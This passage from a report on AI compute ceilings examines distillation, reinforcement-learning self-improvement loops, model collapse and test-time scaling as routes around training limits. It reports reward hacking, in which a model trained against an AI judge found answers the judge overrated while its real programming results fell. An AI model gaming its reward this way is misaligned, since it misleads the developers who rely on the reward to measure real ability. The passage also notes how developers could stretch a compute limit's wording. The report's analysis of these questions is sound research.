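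*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) includes a test in which the teacher and student had the same size and design, so the teacher's only advantage was extra training. The teacher, fine-tuned on GSM8K's school maths problems, solved 20.5 per cent of them, and the student solved 14.4 per cent before distillation. After distillation, students scored higher than the teacher, and those trained on their own text did best. These models are weak by current standards, so the result supports the method but is little evidence of how much it would improve a strong assistant.

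Research on the method has since expanded. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites papers from 2026 that apply it to reasoning over long documents, safety in several languages and models that interpret images.

For a developer under a compute ceiling, on-policy distillation requires a teacher that can still be run, not just a file of its old answers, because the student keeps producing new text for the teacher to assess.

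### Dividing compute between teacher and student

Busbridge and colleagues measured how the quality of a student depends on the compute spent on both models. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the loss on unseen text, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The term after the plus sign measures how imperfectly the student copies the teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 per cent.

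The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the loss the teacher reached. A stronger teacher usually produced a better student, but beyond some point it made the student worse because the student could no longer imitate it well. Because of this capacity gap, the best teacher for a small network is often not the strongest one available.

Distillation beat ordinary pre-training only when the teacher already existed and the student's compute was below a threshold, which was higher for larger students. Above that threshold, ordinary pre-training caught up, since a student with enough text can learn directly what it would have learned from the teacher. When the teacher's training counted toward the compute budget, ordinary pre-training always gave the better student, so distillation made sense only if the teacher had other uses, such as serving customers or training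 several students.

These results suggest that if a ceiling counted the teacher's training, distilling during pre-training would not help a developer who had to train the teacher first. The ceilings described earlier don't count the teacher's training, although the European Commission's rule counts the operations a teacher uses to produce private training data. Under that kind of rule, a large teacher can use up most of the budget. Calculating the teacher's probabilities takes only a forward pass, but with a teacher ten times the student's size, this still takes more than three times as many operations as training the student, unless the developer can reuse probabilities calculated earlier.

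The study is a limited guide to assistants. By the usual formula, even its largest possible run would have taken about 4 × 10^22 operations, and the researchers measured how well models predicted web text, not how well they performed tasks. Web text also contains few worked solutions like R1's, so additional ordinary pre-training could not easily have taught DeepSeek's students what they learned from R1. The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up may therefore not hold for abilities that a teacher gained through reinforcement learning.

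### How much recent progress came from distillation

Ho and colleagues estimated that progress was about 5× a year with distilled models included and about 6× a year without them. If small models owe much of their performance to larger ones, the rate should have been lower without the distilled models.

The test is weak because developers rarely disclose distillation, and in 2026 US laboratories complained that rivals had trained on their outputs. The version with distilled models also added a new family of models, so the difference between the two rates may not be due to distillation alone. Even the low value of k for LLaMA 3.1 could have come from distillation if the smaller models had learned from the larger ones, though as far as Ho and colleagues knew, they had not.

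A model can learn from a stronger one without its developer intending it. DeepSeek says it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that V3 may have learned from them. Removing every distilled model from a dataset of recent assistants may therefore be impossible.

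Large developers have also used distillation openly. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models as families in which distillation during pre-training worked better than ordinary training, but they cite one study that found the opposite. The strongest small models of 2026, such as Qwen 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, come from companies that have much larger models they could learn from.

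### Which teachers a ceiling would leave

If people could keep using models trained before the ceiling, as MIRI's draft would allow, developers could use every form of distillation with open models and could train on the answers of closed ones if their owners allowed it. The teacher models could improve only within the post-training limit. Student models would probably gain on them quickly at first, but a small student would remain further behind on factual knowledge than on reasoning.

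If the owners of closed models shut them down but open weights remained legal, developers would lose little at first, because every form of distillation would still work with the best open model as the teacher. In early 2026 that model was about 8 ECI points behind the best closed one.

A stricter treaty could forbid running any model above the line, as Miotti's 2023 proposal would, but developers could still train new students on text that those models had already written. R1's 800,000 samples would take up at most about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Developers could not use on-policy distillation or request new examples when they found a weakness, and they could match the teacher's probabilities only where someone had saved them. The 2023 imitation study suggests that the lack of new examples would matter a great deal, because its students improved only on tasks that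 the saved text covered well.

Removing everything that came from the stronger models would be much harder. Developers would have to filter model-written text out of all the data collected since the end of 2022, and nobody can reliably identify it. They could use only older text, but their assistants would then know nothing of recent events. The only teachers left would be models trained within the ceiling, which could still be useful. A developer could train several specialist models, each at the limit, and then train one model to imitate them all, as DeepSeek did for V4, if the rules did not count the specialists' training toward the final model.

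DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model gives a rough idea of what developers would lose without stronger teachers. The version trained without a teacher scored 26 points lower on AIME 2024, 17 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 7 points lower on GPQA than the version with one. The loss could be larger, because the base model had probably already learned from text written by other models. It could be smaller, because developers have had more than a year to improve on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, which was new in early 2025.

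## Improving without a stronger model to learn from

A developer who has no stronger model to copy can have a model attempt the same problems many times, check the attempts, and train the model on those that pass. DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The method needs an easy and reliable check, so it works better for mathematics and programming than for open-ended requests such as advice.

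### Training on successful attempts

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version of the method. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions with known answers. Given a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning for every question. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model until scores stopped rising.

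On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J's score rose from 36.6 to 68.8 per cent, compared with 60.0 when it was fine-tuned on the answers alone. Progress stopped when the model could solve no new problems, because a failed attempt provides nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the correct answers to the problems it had failed, asked it to reason towards them, and left these hints out of the training examples. This raised the score to 72.5, about the same as that of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model thirty times larger. On GSM8K's school maths problems the gain was much smaller, from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent, and the hints hardly helped.

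A model can improve by training on its own correct solutions only if it already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2 was too weak to start this process, even on arithmetic. The check for correct solutions must also be hard to pass by luck. A guess on a five-option question, for example, is right a fifth of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to find more solutions, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

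### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

DeepSeek's R1-Zero applied the same idea to a much stronger model, the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. The company collected about 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program could check. In each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Every answer earned a reward for a correct result and another for the required format. The algorithm then compared each answer with the other 15:

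advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring any reward for format, earn 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer earns the average reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

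The rise on AIME 2024 took 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports progress on MATH, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The model soon solved 90 to 95 per cent of the easier problems, and its score on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Its answers became longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times more frequent. DeepSeek does not report a plateau. Scores jumped at about step 8,200, when the company doubled the maximum answer length.

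Leaked questions could explain some of the AIME result, because DeepSeek collected V3's pre-training text until July 2024, after the exam. They are less likely to explain R1-Zero's 88.1 per cent on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which was held after July 2024. The ordinary assistant version of V3 scored 43.2 per cent on the same olympiad.

R1-Zero was nevertheless a poor assistant. It scored 46.6 per cent on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, compared with 86.1 for V3. It was also not a clean test of learning without a stronger model, because the web text used to pre-train V3 contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the pre-training text also included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

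### Where the new information comes from

A model's own text contains no information that wasn't already in its weights or the question, but checking whether that text is correct can add some. If one attempt in 64 is correct, identifying it takes about 6 bits of information, which come from the answer key or the test program. The people who wrote the questions and answers are therefore still teaching the model, though with far less work than writing out solutions would take.

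A Python interpreter returns the exact output of any working program, not just a pass or fail result, even when the model could not have predicted that output. A model that writes its own programs can therefore generate new problems with reliable answers, without anyone preparing an answer key.

Sampling a model many times can also produce better answers for it to learn from. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent without any outside check. A developer could train the model to give that majority answer on its first attempt. This would only help on questions where the model's most common answer is correct, and on other questions the training would reinforce its most common error.

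### Tasks without a checker

Programs can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests, but they cannot easily tell whether advice on a difficult letter is good. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to check, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where each check takes a long time. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that language tasks, unlike board games, often have no well-defined environment and no reliable automatic check.

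Developers can instead use a model as the judge. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers to everyday requests, four times per pair, and trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Since R1 came from the same base model as V3, this was close to a model learning from its own judgement. During the training stage that used these rewards, R1's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 per cent.

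As with Phi-4, part of that gain may come from learning to score well with the judge, since DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's judging instructions to collect V3's comparisons. But R1 also did well with real users. In January 2025 it shared first place in a Chatbot Arena ranking that corrects for answer style and is based on people's votes between anonymous models.

Longer training against a judge can make a model worse. DeepSeek found that the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming fell, because the model had found answers that the judge overrated. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the judge's rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. By contrast, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from fixed rules.

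Some researchers are trying to do without a separate judge. *G-Zero* (2026) describes methods that reward a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer, or that use signals from inside the network. It warns that these systems still need careful filtering of their training data.

### Systems that set their own problems

A model can also write the questions, which matters if people cannot supply enough hard ones. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both wrote and solved programming tasks, starting from a single program that returned its input unchanged. The model wrote new programs and inputs, and Python ran them to get the outputs. It then had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples.

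The reward for writing a task was 1 minus the share of attempts that solved it, or zero if every attempt or no attempt succeeded. This favoured tasks that were hard but possible. Training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on nine programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. The best earlier model of this size, trained by reinforcement learning on questions that people had selected, averaged 48.6. Alibaba's ordinary 7-billion-parameter assistant averaged 46.7, so the improvement over a normal product was modest.

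Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2, although both came from the same family and started within about 5 points of each other. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving, while the larger ones were still gaining after 200 steps. This gives limited support to Forethought's suspicion that reinforcement learning works better at scale.

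R-Zero, also from 2025, removed the Python check. It trained two copies of the same model, one to write mathematics questions and the other to solve them, and used the solver's most common answer as the answer key. The question writer received the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agreed. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) continued this process for ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

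Li and colleagues found two causes:

- **Faulty questions.** The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero kept questions on which the solver's answers partly agreed, and this filter reduced the valid share further, to about 28 per cent. A question with a missing condition also produces scattered answers, so it can look like a difficult one.
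- **Repetition.** Three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalised similar wording, but the writer could repeat a task with different words or numbers.

To test the effect of faulty questions, they trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions, 507 of which were invalid. The copy trained on the original questions scored 46.5. The other, trained after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired the invalid questions, scored 49.9.

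Their own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, and uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare each new question with eight others and reject repeats. Its best score, 51.9, came in the tenth round. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that such a loop can keep improving, but GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the data used to teach the solver about invalid questions. R-Quest mixed some of those examples into every later round, so a much stronger model helped keep the loop stable.

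| System | Starting model | Check | Average or test score | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | known answers | 36.6 to 72.5 (CommonsenseQA) | when it solved no new problems |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | known answers and tests | 15.6 to 77.9 (AIME 2024) | none reported in 10,400 steps |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 (nine tests) | none by step 200 |
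| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | majority answer | 46.2 to 49.1 (seven tests) | third round, then collapse |
| R-Quest | Qwen3-4B-Base | majority answer, after removing invalid questions | 46.2 to 51.9 (seven tests) | none in ten rounds |

Other systems from 2026 also gained only a few points or stopped improving early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) used questions written by another model to train models to search for information. Its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models peaked after about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) applied the approach to models that interpret images and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on visual mathematics from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, but five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline like R-Zero's.

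Adding outside information seems to help. *SPADE* (2026) notes that PasoDoble, which draws its questions from a collection of pre-training text, kept improving after R-Zero had levelled off. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) added a small set of human-written examples to R-Zero's loop to get the same benefit. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports that these systems usually collapse unless they both control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something outside the model.

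### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

A higher score may mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model can never solve a problem, pass@k is zero for every k. If it solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, pass@1 is 2 per cent and pass@64 is 73 per cent. Raising the success rate to 50 per cent would increase pass@1 by 48 percentage points but pass@64 by only about 27.

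*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models and argued that current methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models did as well or sometimes better. The paper suggests that training may explore too narrowly to find new kinds of solution.

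*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a small experiment on 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Without that training, the model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts. But these were school problems with numerical answers, so a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning in 64 attempts. The paper also found that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when the marking ignored formatting, which it counts as a modest real gain in reasoning.

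*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training rarely expands the range of problems a model can solve, because the model never solves the problems it most needs to learn from. With 16 attempts per question, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will succeed at least once only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The paper proposes a curriculum that orders the training problems so that learning from one group brings the next within reach.

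STaR's arithmetic experiment shows how a model could improve without a stronger one to learn from. At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. It learned each length after mastering the one before, and after 16 rounds it scored 89.5 per cent on sums of up to five digits. In a later test it solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, longer than any it had trained on. But addition follows the same procedure at every length, and few useful skills divide into such regular steps.

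Both sides agree that reinforcement learning makes models much more reliable, which is valuable in an assistant because users usually ask only once. They disagree about how long the gains can continue. If the base model sets the limit, reinforcement learning would bring one large improvement, after which a ceiling on pre-training would also limit reasoning. If curricula can raise the limit, developers could keep improving a model of fixed size for longer, using more post-training compute.

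### Model collapse

Some critics expect any model that learns from model-written text to get worse. The concern comes from experiments in which each new model trains only on text from the previous one, and errors build up while rare words, facts and styles disappear. Researchers call this model collapse, but they define the term differently. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare kinds of data.

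Collapse depends largely on whether the original human data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that error grows without limit when each generation's synthetic data replace the earlier data, but not when they are added to the earlier data. The error stays bounded even if every generation adds as much text as the original human collection, so that the human share falls to a tenth after nine generations and keeps shrinking. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved a similar result for a standard statistical method of fitting models, under certain assumptions and with enough data in each generation. It also gave examples in which the assumptions fail and models collapse quickly.

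*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its analysis, mixing in real data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and collapse can be worse in larger models if the synthetic data are poor. But it counts any lasting disadvantage compared with the same amount of purely real data as collapse. Models trained on a mixture can perform worse than models trained only on human text without getting worse in every generation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the confusion over the term "model collapse", adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent runaway error but not necessary.

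A developer under a ceiling could easily meet these conditions. The ceiling would prevent each model from training on more text than the last, as accumulation normally requires, but the developer could still choose the mixture of real and synthetic text. Public collections of filtered web text already hold far more than a compute-optimal model could use at 10^23 operations. Most of these theories also assume that nobody checks the synthetic data, whereas STaR and R1-Zero trained on answers that had passed a test. R-Zero's decline is a more relevant warning than the theories, because its filter measured agreement instead of correctness.

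### What reinforcement learning costs in compute

DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the number used to train V3. R1-Zero took 101,000 of these, creating fine-tuning data took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000. Converting these hours into operations is harder, because chips do far fewer operations per second when they generate text than when they pre-train.

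Counting tokens avoids that problem. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers. Each token took about 10 operations per active parameter, the usual 8 for generating it and learning from it plus 2 for comparing the model with an earlier version. With 37 billion active parameters, that is about 370 billion operations per token. The average answer length is uncertain, so the table gives one estimate that assumes every answer was the maximum length and another that assumes 6,094 tokens, the average for the mathematics solutions that DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning. The last two rows add R1's own training in proportion to its chip-hours.

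| Assumption | R1-Zero (FLOP) | All of R1's post-training (FLOP) | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at half their peak speed | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8% |
| Chips as fast as in V3's training | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Every answer at maximum length | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Answers of 6,094 tokens | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.5% |

The estimates from chip speed must be too high, since even answers of maximum length would not have needed that many operations. R1's post-training therefore probably fitted within MIRI's proposed limit of 10^23 operations, although the earlier estimate from chip-hours was well above it. An inspector who relied on chip-hours could overestimate the compute used in a reinforcement learning run by a factor of ten or more.

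For a model of V3's size, 10^23 operations would be enough for about 270 billion tokens, or 44 million answers of 6,094 tokens, about eight times as many as R1-Zero's training used. A smaller network could produce proportionally more. The limit would therefore allow a lot of reinforcement learning by the standards of early 2025, though developers have since greatly increased the amount they use.

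The limit would matter more for problems at the edge of a model's ability. If V3 solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts of 6,000 tokens each, finding one solution takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. With 10^23 operations, a developer could find about 225,000 such solutions, but only about 2,250 if the model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts. Learning from the solutions would add almost nothing to the total. MIRI's wording covers processes that optimise a model's parameters, so a developer could argue that the search itself was not training. Inspectors could still refuse the later fine-tuning if it needed approval and the coalition had not allowed the method.

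## Compute spent when the assistant is used

Users can often get a better answer from a trained model by letting it do more computation on the question, which does not count toward a limit on training compute. The model can reason for longer, attempt the question many times, search through partial solutions, work alongside copies of itself, or use tools such as web search. Researchers call most of these methods "test-time scaling" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). On most language tasks, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer. This substitution works only over a limited range, and best when answers are easy to check.

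### Longer reasoning

Developers now train even very small models to reason before they answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 has a thinking mode in versions as small as 2.3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B reasons unless the user turns reasoning off. Many models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason.

Comparing one model with reasoning on and off shows how the extra tokens affect accuracy, because the weights stay the same. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. With reasoning on, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 77.1 per cent, and the average answer grew from 1,943 to 8,728 tokens.

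Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes roughly half of the tenfold saving from reasoning models to the training and half to longer answers, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If the two effects multiply, each contributes a factor of about 3. This split is based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning, and gains were very small on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken.

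Extra reasoning also brings diminishing gains. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's two highest effort settings on the science test GPQA Diamond. Reasoning made up 76.7 per cent of the cost at the lower setting and 85.5 per cent at the higher one. If the other costs stayed the same, spending on reasoning rose by about 80 per cent, for what the paper describes as a small gain in accuracy. Small models can reason for longer than they need to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". The model's answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and its accuracy on competition mathematics hardly changed.

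### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 64 per cent after 20 attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The user benefits only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A proof checker for formal mathematics can do this without accepting a wrong proof, so the user can keep trying until one passes.

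Across a set of problems, the formula overestimates how many repeated attempts will solve if it uses the average success rate, because some problems are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that succeeds on 27 per cent of attempts at competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 per cent of them. The measured success rates for individual problems imply only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

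Most checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user picks an accepted answer at random. Iyengar's formula then becomes:

success = (p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = p + f × (1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt. The factor in brackets on the right is the chance that it accepts at least one of the n attempts, and p / s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted answer but do not change p / s. The table shows the result when p is 5 per cent.

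| Wrong answers accepted | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 59% | 84% | 84% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| 1 in 5 | 5% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

This model writes 19 wrong answers for every correct one. A checker that accepts 1 in 20 wrong answers therefore lets through almost as many wrong answers as correct ones.

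Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, but this fails when the most common answer is wrong. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were put to a vote, accuracy on the competition problems stayed near 43 per cent, even when at least one answer was correct for 98 per cent of them. Asking other models to judge the answers has a similar weakness, because judges often make the same mistake. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were marked correct by at least six of eight judges, so adding judges often repeats the mistake.

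Imperfect checkers limit weak models most. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many programs for HumanEval's short Python problems, kept those that passed the original tests, then ran many more hidden tests on them. Weaker models' programs more often passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When they counted a faulty program as harmful rather than merely useless, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The exact numbers may not apply to today's assistants, since the problems were simple and the models were from 2024, but any checker that accepts some wrong answers has the same effect.

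### Search, cooperating copies and tools

Search uses computation to evaluate partial solutions, so the system can drop bad lines early and explore promising ones further. The most striking results come from games such as Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to suggest moves and then looks many moves ahead. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Most requests to an assistant lack Go's clear rules and definite winner. Researchers have applied search to language models by branching their reasoning into several paths. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that accuracy with one such method rose by about the same amount each time the number of steps explored doubled.

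Several copies of a model can divide a task between them or criticise one another's work. Running another copy requires no training, so a ceiling on training compute would not limit the number of copies. However, copies share the same weaknesses, and different models can have similar ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. Studies that Iyengar cites found that results depend on the number of agents, how much they differ, and the software coordinating them.

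Tools give a model information or exact calculations that it cannot produce reliably on its own. For a web search, the model writes a query, a program fetches pages, and the model reads them as part of its input. A network with 3 billion active parameters can read 10,000 tokens of search results with 6 × 10^13 operations, which takes an H100 about a tenth of a second at half its peak speed. Search therefore takes little compute to supply facts that a small network has not stored, if the model writes a suitable query and can recognise a reliable page. Running code lets the model do long calculations exactly and test its own programs, which makes repeated attempts more useful. The studies of exchange rates below do not measure how much training compute tools can replace.

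### How much training compute inference can replace

The table gives estimates of how much more computation, or how many more tokens, a model needs per answer to make up for less training compute.

| Source | Task or method | Cut in training compute | Extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | most language tasks | 10× | 10× to 100× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | tasks with sequential reasoning | 100× | 100× to 1,000× |
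| Villalobos and Atkinson | the board game Hex, with search | 10× | about 40× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | code and formal proofs with cheap checking | 1,000× to 10,000× | 100,000× to 1,000,000× |
| Epoch AI | longer reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 3× | 10× to 20× as many tokens |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond, at a score of 70% | 10× | 14× to 25× as many tokens |

Villalobos and Atkinson made their estimates in 2023, before reasoning models existed. The largest savings they estimated are the least certain, because they extended the trend for programming problems well beyond their data. In similar data on mathematics, extra attempts eventually stopped helping.

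The most recent estimate comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which Ruiloba Portilla (2026) wrote as a MIRI fellow. He grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25×, but the two token counts differ by only 14×.

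Token counts probably overstate the extra computation, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer active parameters. If the smaller models had 3.2 times fewer, as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies, 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations. But smaller models may have learned from larger ones, which would make training compute look easier to replace than it would be under a worldwide ceiling.

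OpenAI's two open models allow a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same day. It trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. Ruiloba Portilla compared both at low and high reasoning effort, and the larger model scored higher in every comparison. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model's advantage from extra reasoning was greater on harder benchmarks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical study, similarly found that extra attempts can help more than extra training when a good judge is available, but that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

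Inference compute can replace training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens for models released in each half-year. That number has generally risen, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning. His analysis does not cover repeated attempts at the same task.

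### The cost of each answer

A model can be expensive to use even if it was cheap to train. In Scher's comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B used fewer operations than the older and larger Qwen2.5-72B but cost more to test because it wrote far more tokens.

Sometimes the smaller model uses more operations as well. In tests by *OckBench* (2025), Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per question and answered 21.5 per cent correctly. The largest model in the same family, with 17 billion active parameters, averaged 26,200 tokens and answered 67.5 per cent correctly. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, the small model used about 2.1 × 10^15 operations per question, more than twice the large model's total of about 8.9 × 10^14.

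A popular assistant can easily use more compute answering users than it took to train. Villalobos and Atkinson consider 300 million users who each ask one question a day and receive 1,000 tokens, or about 110 trillion tokens a year. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 operations has about 91 billion parameters, so producing those tokens would take 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times its training compute. Without a limit on training compute, the company could save money by training more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates that the cheapest way to reach a given performance generally uses about equal compute for both. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a model that costs less to train but more to run is cheaper overall only below a certain volume of use. A limit would therefore raise costs most for companies serving many people,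 and hardly at all for someone who needs a few good answers.

How a model is expected to be used also affects what a developer should train under a compute ceiling. A larger network trained on less text may be best if users will accept the model's first answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a smaller network trained on far more text is better if users will sample many answers on a fixed inference budget, because the budget then covers more attempts.

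### Does this weaken training thresholds?

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that scaling up inference could undermine rules based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* also argues that governance centred on training has limits when models can use more compute when they are run. Ord suggests thresholds may still be useful because current methods of scaling inference reach plateaus, the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute, and models above the threshold benefit from inference too. He considers a lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference.

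Ruiloba Portilla replies that models trained with more compute score higher at any level of token use, so a limit on training compute still limits the best performance. His data support this for the benchmarks he studied, which are mostly technical and easy to mark. The data also make Ord's example look unlikely for most tasks, because it requires a thousandfold saving in training compute, and Villalobos and Atkinson found savings that large only where answers are easy to check.

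Cost would not stop someone from having a model make thousands of attempts at a single valuable or dangerous task. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, made 10,000 attempts at one problem, each about 8,700 tokens long, it would use about 2.3 × 10^18 operations. Sixteen H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in about 24 minutes, for roughly $13 at $2 per chip-hour. That many attempts would be far too expensive for every question from millions of users. For a single valuable or dangerous task, the main limits are whether the model can ever find the answer and whether anyone can recognise it.

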